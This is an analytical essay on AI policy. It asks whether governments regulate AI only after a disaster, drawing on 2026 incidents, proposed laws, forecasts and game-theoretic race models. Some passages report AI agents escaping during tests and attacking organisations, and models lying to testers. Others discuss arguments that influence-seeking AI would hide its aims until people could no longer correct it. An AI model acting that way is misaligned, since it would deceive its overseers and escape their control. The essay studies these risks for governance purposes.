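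*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the government let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

The directive is mixed evidence on whether governments act before a disaster. It was binding and costly, and the government imposed it because of what a model might enable rather than in response to a disaster. But the stated concern was national security, which could mean ordinary espionage or hacking rather than a global catastrophe. The order also left Americans free to use the model, which makes it look like a measure against foreign misuse rather than against a model that might escape control. That form may just reflect the powers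 officials had available, since export law is about foreigners. Without the government's reasons, the directive is weak evidence of a response to catastrophic risk. It does show that Washington can stop a commercial AI model quickly.

That summer the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under this system, officials can get up to 30 days of early access to a new model, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports.

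### Washington after the incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The reported harm was to computer systems and the people who had to repair them. There were no known deaths, but such incidents still qualify as potential focusing events in Birkland's sense.

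The strongest political reaction came in September, after Coxon's resignation. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) found the response more immediate and bipartisan than in four earlier episodes. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then backed a slower pace of development. This warning apparently moved politicians more than the break-ins had, but it may have persuaded people partly because the break-ins had already happened, and nobody can separate the two effects.

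Congress did not pass a law in response to the alarm. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it had passed safeguards. He refused, saying that Congress would "lose the race to China" if it rushed into an emergency session, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus on what to do and that the president still opposed regulation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that a few senators were still trying, but that there was essentially no chance left of action before the November elections.

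President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and a review by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

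After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to hold the board reviews by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the companies keep their promises, but a company that misses one faces no stated penalty.

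On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in about early February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton said the task force was considering a legal duty to report incidents, and gave the visa applications as a reason. If the duty becomes law, it will be a clear case of even a small incident leading to a rule.

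Other steps were also limited. The Federal Trade Commission and the Senate are conducting inquiries into AI companies. These inquiries can lead to restrictions but don't impose any. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which has the same modest purpose as the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl. California passed more AI laws that month, but it had already legislated on catastrophic risk the year before, so the new laws don't show that the incidents made the state willing to act.

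### Europe and Britain

The European Union already had a law it could apply when the incidents happened. It sent its first information requests to developers of general-purpose models in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. It is not entirely clear how binding the requests are. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, though they risk a fine if they answer misleadingly.

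In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI companies' warnings might be partly marketing, but that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the law does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts reject this reading, the law would not cover the kind of accident that has occurred.

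Punto Informatico prematurely announced an investigation in its headline. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

On the night of Thursday 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took several services offline. It later confirmed that the attack was deliberate. Payments continued as normal, and the department had found no evidence that personal details were stolen, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

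On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the DWP cyber attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating this as an established forensic finding, because the government has not identified the tools, the methods or the attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre had recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which makes Burnham's statement plausible but doesn't confirm it. The centre also said that these attacks exploited old weaknesses, and that AI let attackers work faster and more persistently at a lower cost but gave them no new abilities.

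Burnham first responded to the disruptive attack by ordering an investigation, an expert review and a rapid check of cyber defences across the government. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact when it leads the G20 in 2027. The government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in 2025 to help defend computer systems. None of these measures limits what AI developers may build, which is reasonable if the attackers used ordinary tools on old weaknesses.

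### Congress and the plans for "the day after"

The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for AI legislation in Washington more than any single incident had. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. These measures are binding, and no disaster prompted them. But people object to data centres mostly because of electricity, water and noise, so the votes are weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

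By early December there were three serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
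- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company increases its models' capabilities.

Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a Republican sponsor. Most of it, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, the main duties would not begin until September 2028.

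Congress is not close to passing any of these proposals. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

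On 9 October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a first catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. The executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after such an event, mainly by educating members of Congress. Ya Libnan reprinted the Axios article as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026).

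The report relies largely on unnamed people, and later coverage, such as NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, repeats it without independent confirmation. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The report still adds to Russell's story about one unnamed executive, because it describes similar expectations at several companies and what those companies are doing about them.

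The companies' preparations make sense if Kingdon is right that a crisis helps proposals that already exist. The Progressive's article, from the opposing side, had used the same reasoning in April to ask for emergency legislation that Congress could pass as soon as a window opened. If only the companies have a draft ready, a disaster could produce the law they prefer. Representative Yassamin Ansari objected that "it shouldn't take a catastrophe for Washington to regulate AI companies," according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*.

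### A forecast of government restrictions

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel estimated the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey two days before the June directive. The directive did not count because the question was about blocking a model's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. Withdrawing a model even a day after launch would not count. The distinction is fair in a forecasting question, which needs exact terms, but it matters little for the claim about whether governments act before a disaster. The 50% estimate leaves out intervention against models already released, which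 is more disruptive and had happened by the time the institute published the figure.

Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Europe's new regulatory powers and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments don't need to act when companies hold back models voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

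The panel's other answers suggest that its members don't believe the strong claim. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median chance of such an event by 2031 was 25%, apparently on the assumption that one happens at all. That makes the overall chance by 2031 about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. Even if every such event led immediately to a restriction, that would explain only 16 of the 50 percentage points. The other 34 would have to come from restrictions without a disaster of that size. This estimate is rough because it subtracts the medians of separate questions, and a smaller incident could still trigger a restriction. But if the 25% is already the overall chance, the gap is still 25 points.

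### Modest laws and costly ones

The table sets out the main steps and what they demand of AI developers.

| Step | What came before it | Does it bind developers? | Burden on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force 2024, enforceable August 2026 | ChatGPT and warnings | yes | moderate, high if the Commission restricts a model |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | warnings and a vetoed bill | yes | low |
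| US export directive, June 2026 | a reported jailbreak | yes, for 18 days | very high |
| White House accord, September 2026 | incidents and warnings | no | low |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | incidents | partly | low |
| British reviews and cabinet committee, November 2026 | attack on a ministry | no | none |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE proposals, late 2026 | incidents, warnings and an election | not law | high |

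On one reading, the first two rows refute the strong claim, because the European Union and California passed binding laws before any AI disaster, and both laws name catastrophic harms that nobody had seen. It is probably true that most of the AI Act deals with ordinary harms and that ChatGPT's popularity did more than fear of catastrophe to extend it. But legislators often have several motives, and the European duties on systemic risk exist partly because of forecasts. The Commission can enforce those duties with large fines.

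The other reading is that these laws could pass because they require little of companies. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish and report information, and it passed only after Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill. Nobody has yet paid a fine under the European rules for general-purpose models. Measures that would slow companies down, such as licences and limits on the pace of development, are still bills. Drug and environmental law followed the same pattern.

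The second reading describes the record better, but it replaces the strong claim with a narrower one, that governments adopt costly and lasting limits on AI only after a disaster. The June directive was costly but did not last. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market is lasting, and using it would be costly. Using it before a disaster would contradict the narrower claim as well, unless the claim's defenders called that measure modest too. They would have to say in advance what counts as costly for the claim to be testable.

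The incidents of 2026 can't yet settle the weak claim either. Proposals in Congress became much stronger after them, which is consistent with visible harm making action more likely. But Coxon's warning, the companies' own calls for restraint and an election all came in the same few months. It is also early, since even the 1938 drug law took nine months and only five had passed since the Hugging Face break-in. If Congress passes a licensing law in 2027 without a major disaster, the narrower claim will fail. If it passes nothing, a hostile president and divided parties would explain the failure at least as well as the lack of a disaster.

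## Whether an AI disaster would come in time and lead to the right response

Some people who want strict limits on AI take comfort from the claim that governments act after disasters, and expect a limited AI disaster to shock them into action before a catastrophe. For this to work, a smaller disaster has to come first, people have to notice it and blame AI, governments have to slow AI down instead of racing ahead, and their measures have to fit the larger danger. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only about 41%.

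People in AI safety call such a disaster a warning shot. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term to a 2019 post by Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like*. He imagined a world where people hand more and more work to AI systems, some of which seek influence. He thought people might not manage to respond until they had a clear warning shot, because the risk is hard to measure and reducing it may be expensive. But he added that if developers are good at catching small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Catching those failures could therefore remove the evidence that would have persuaded governments to do more.

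### Whether a smaller disaster comes first

Forecasters expect a disaster of some kind. On the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. That puts the experts' chance of one by 2035 at about 31%, so if dangerous AI arrives within a decade, as some people expect, the disaster may well come too late to prompt governments to act first.

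The date is very uncertain, though. Experts in the 2026 Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI systems with dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The panel's answers imply only about 16% by 2031, for an event that could be far less deadly. The Delphi study's broader definition of harm may explain some of the difference.

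The panel also did not estimate how often a smaller AI disaster would come first in the cases that would otherwise end in global catastrophe. The hope for a warning depends on how often that happens. A forecaster could give a 62% chance to a deadly AI event by 2050 and a 5% chance to a global catastrophe, and still think that every such catastrophe would arrive without a smaller disaster before it.

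Those may be the cases where a warning is least likely. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a hostile superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time. It also argues that damage need not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Christiano's reasoning is similar. While people can still correct AI systems, the ones that seek influence gain it by being useful and looking harmless. They have a reason to behave differently only once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at the same time.

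Christiano expected that point to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is weakest. A disaster that people expected to serve as a warning could therefore set off the catastrophe instead.

The argument that AI would hide its aims is strongest for a system with stable goals and an accurate idea of its own abilities, and current systems may have neither. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model that wanted to protect its goals might have to act before it was ready. A model that is very good at software but poor at predicting people might also overestimate its chances and get caught. People caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, although that doesn't show the agents were trying to gain lasting power.

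The argument is weak when applied to disasters that people cause with AI. Criminals and armies use new tools as soon as they are useful, so smaller attacks will probably come before larger ones. Members of the panel most often expected the first major harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems were the next most common answer. A smaller disaster is therefore fairly likely to come first, but people may learn from it about hacking or unreliable software and little about losing control of AI.

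### Whether people see it and blame AI

An event can work as a warning only if people interpret it as one. They are more likely to see it that way if the harm is sudden, easy to picture and worse than they thought possible, and if they can trace it to AI. Few likely disasters meet all these conditions.

A pandemic would frighten people most, but it would be very hard to trace. Scientists still disagree about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. Investigators might have to prove both that somebody designed the pathogen and that the person could not have done it without AI. The best evidence would probably be chatbot conversation records, but a company might not have kept them, and no company would have them if the designer ran a model on a private computer.

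Attacks on infrastructure are easier to notice, provided they disrupt daily life. In 2021 criminals broke into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did not damage the pipeline, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol across the region. A more technically sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little impression outside the security profession.

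Even a visible attack may not turn people against AI. The British government suspected that attackers used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions but had not identified them. As more criminals use AI for ordinary hacking, its role in any one attack will seem less remarkable. Companies can also argue that defenders need better AI to keep up with attackers. This may be correct, and it leads to more AI development.

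Failures that do no serious harm can teach people to ignore warnings. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Because the shuttles returned safely, NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable. Feynman later argued that the damage was a sign that something was wrong, and that the safe landings did not show the seals were safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalization of deviance.

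Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with AI. Models had already lied to testers and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, and in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's reaction as a collective shrug. They argue that it won't be news when later systems try a little harder, and that by the time an attempt succeeds it will be too late to respond. The break-ins of 2026 drew a stronger reaction, but nobody can separate their effect from that of Coxon's warning.

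### Restraint or a faster race

Governments that take a disaster seriously could still decide to build AI faster, to make sure a rival doesn't get there first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a larger danger does nothing to slow such a race. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are each trying to be the first to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader gains its full value *V*. If the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer the damage *D*. The expected results are

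leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Each rival prefers to lead if leading gives a better result than following. The damage appears in both results, so it cancels when we subtract the result of following from the result of leading, which leaves *πV* − *I*. The choice therefore doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth $5 trillion, costs $1 trillion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. A warning shot raises both rivals' estimates of what an unsafe system would cost each of them from $50 trillion to $100 trillion.

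| Expected result, in trillions of dollars | Lead | Follow | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | −7 | −10 | 0 |
| After the warning | −17 | −20 | 0 |

Leading is $3 trillion better than following in both rows, so the rivals race before and after the warning, even though they expect to lose by racing. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from $1.25 trillion to $13.75 trillion before the warning, and from $1.25 trillion to $26.25 trillion after it. The range widens because AGI must be worth far more to justify the risk after the warning, while the value at which the race begins stays the same.

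The warning can even speed up the race if each rival thinks it is the more careful one. If a government gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of leading over following rises from $8 trillion before the warning to $13 trillion after it. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their own work as a way to keep less careful competitors from getting there first.

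The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if you don't. Each rival therefore compares leading only with following, and not with the last column of the table, where nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. If a government could trust its rival to wait, it would compare −7 with 0, and the full size of the disaster would count in its decision. In this example, mutual restraint is just as stable as the race, because a government that broke it would expect to lose $7 trillion. Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found in 2025 that restraint can be stable when the cost of unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. They modelled rivals who had not yet started to race, whereas he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

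His argument also assumes that a disaster would hurt both rivals equally, so the damage cancels out when each government compares leading with following. That is reasonable for extinction but not for most smaller disasters. If the follower would lose $30 trillion instead of $50 trillion, following would cost $6 trillion and leading would cost $7 trillion, so each government would rather let the other go first. The race would also stop in this example if the loser could keep 40% of AGI's value.

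Tan's argument is about a warning that makes the rivals expect more damage, but a warning shot might also make them less confident that they can build a safe system. With these numbers, though, leading would remain the better choice unless the chance of safety fell from 80% to below 20%.

Tan thinks a severe warning shot could still help by leading governments to change the incentives. Governments could require a developer to deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, or they could require the winner to share the gains with the loser. He concedes that a deposit large enough to remove the problem completely would be twice what global ruin would cost each player, which nobody could pay.

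Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, are more hopeful that a crisis could make binding cooperation possible. They agree that it is close to impossible in normal times. The United States prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation, and China can't accept inspections that would let outsiders access confidential models. In a crisis, however, leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block them, and the harm from doing nothing becomes obvious. This opportunity is brief, because attention moves on or another crisis begins.

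Whether governments use the opening depends, in their view, on four conditions. Leaders have to present the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Someone needs accepted authority to act, and governments need an existing way to coordinate. The main players' incentives have to roughly align.

Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter international rules for banks, known as Basel III. But banking regulators from the leading economies had been meeting in Basel since the 1970s, and no country expected weak banks to make it the dominant world power. Wilkinson and colleagues also discuss the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. It led governments to strengthen their national cybersecurity agencies, which they could do without a treaty.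 The researchers chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases can't show how often a crisis leads to cooperation.

Crises usually activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones, according to Chatham House. An AI crisis would have few international mechanisms to activate. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 may become one, but it is very new.

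The two arguments are compatible. The rival governments Tan describes would both be better off waiting, but neither can rely on the other to wait. A disaster that both see at the same time could give them an occasion to agree, and inspections would give them a reason to trust the agreement. Tan expects such monitoring to calm the race while both sides are still far from AGI. Close to AGI, it could intensify the race, because a government that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Governments that want inspections to work would therefore need to start them early, and would probably also need an agreement on sharing the gains from AGI.

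### Whether the response fits the danger

A government can respond forcefully to a disaster and still choose the wrong measure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan, where the organisers were based, and in 2003 invaded Iraq, which had not taken part. George W. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and his officials disagreed about how far to use American power. Some had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s, and the attacks made their fears seem more reasonable and their plan easier to win support for. The administration publicly justified the invasion mainly by saying that Iraq had chemical, biological and perhaps nuclear weapons programmes, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards.

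Yudkowsky and Soares find this precedent encouraging. If a shock could lead to war with a country that had little to do with it, politicians might also use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided enough of them already wanted to. The precedent is also a warning to people who want such a ban, because the attacks increased the influence of officials who had a plan ready and whose fears fit the situation, but being prepared did not make them right about Iraq.

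After an AI disaster, the group with a response ready might be one that wants more AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to develop vaccines. They could also say that the terrorist fooled the chatbot only because it wasn't intelligent enough to recognise the trick. If a foreign government used AI to attack power stations, Americans might call for a national project to build superior AI first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under such a project.

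Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever there is the political will. For example, governments would need to know where the specialised chips for training large models are, and companies would need emergency plans. They favour a worldwide halt, though someone who puts the risk far lower could still want governments to have the option. But the off switch would give governments lasting power over computing, and Barnett and Scher themselves see a medium risk that a harmful political order becomes permanent under their plan.

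Wilkinson and colleagues have similar advice for people who don't expect extinction. Governments could draft treaties now, including a list of unacceptable AI risks, and specify in law which events would trigger emergency powers. They could also give their AI security institutes the authority to act in a crisis instead of just advising. Writing the agreements in separate modules is an especially sensible proposal, because nobody knows what the disaster will be. A treaty about AI systems that escape human control would help little if criminals used AI to shut down a payment system.

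Even a well-prepared government may not learn what to fix after an AI disaster. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Six of the seven missions later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't investigate failures in this way. When a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. If that remains true, an inquiry into an AI disaster could establish which company was careless, but not how to build a safe model. Governments might then have to choose between limiting development and accepting another disaster.

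### How the response enters the risk estimates

Some forecasters on the standing panel gave a global catastrophe a low probability because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules. An illustrative calculation shows how much this expectation can matter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a warning shot comes first, and that governments never respond effectively without one. The risk of catastrophe is 15% without an effective response and 2% with one. If *e* is the chance of an effective response after a warning, the total risk is

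0.40 × 15% + 0.60 × [*e* × 2% + (1 − *e*) × 15%]

| Chance of an effective response after a warning | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 14% |
| 50% | about 11% |
| 90% | about 8% |

Two people with the same views about the technology can thus give estimates of 14% and 8% because they disagree about politics. But confidence in governments can't lower the estimate below 7.2%, which would be the risk even if an effective response were certain after every warning. Six of those percentage points would come from cases without a warning.

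The calculation also assumes that the danger is the same whether or not a warning comes. This is too optimistic if the most dangerous systems are the ones that hide their aims. Suppose the risk without a response is 25% where there is no warning and about 8.3% where there is one, so that the average is still 15%. A 90% chance of an effective response would then reduce the total risk to about 11.6%, instead of 8%.

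The calculation's drop from 15% to 2% is also generous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. When they assumed that governments and companies take practical steps, that number fell to five, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The experts evidently thought moderate measures would help, but much less than the calculation assumes.

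Officials can easily misuse a forecast that already includes their own response. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% because she is 90% confident that governments will act after a warning. If officials see her estimate, decide the danger is tolerable and don't prepare, her reason for the estimate no longer holds. If the chance of an effective response falls to 10%, her own assumptions imply a risk of about 14%. Surveys could prevent this confusion by asking for two estimates, one assuming an effective response and one assuming none.

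### When people wait for a disaster

People who believe the strong claim can help make it come true. If legislators think that no serious AI law can pass before a disaster, they have little reason to draft one or spend political capital on it. Donors and campaigners may likewise hold back their money until after a disaster. No law then passes, which seems to prove that they were right to wait.

In the illustrative calculation, early effort is worth a lot even if it usually fails. Take the case with a 50% chance of an effective response after a warning, where the total risk is 11.1%. Now add a 30% chance that governments act effectively before any warning comes. The total becomes

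0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 11.1% ≈ 8.4%

Improving only the response to a warning would achieve the same reduction if the chance of an effective response rose from 50% to about 85%. Early action is so valuable here because it also helps in the 40% of cases where no warning comes.

The strong claim does encourage people who expect to need a draft bill to have one ready when the disaster happens, but it gives them no reason to try to pass it now. An early attempt can help a later one even if it fails, as California's vetoed bill helped SB 53.
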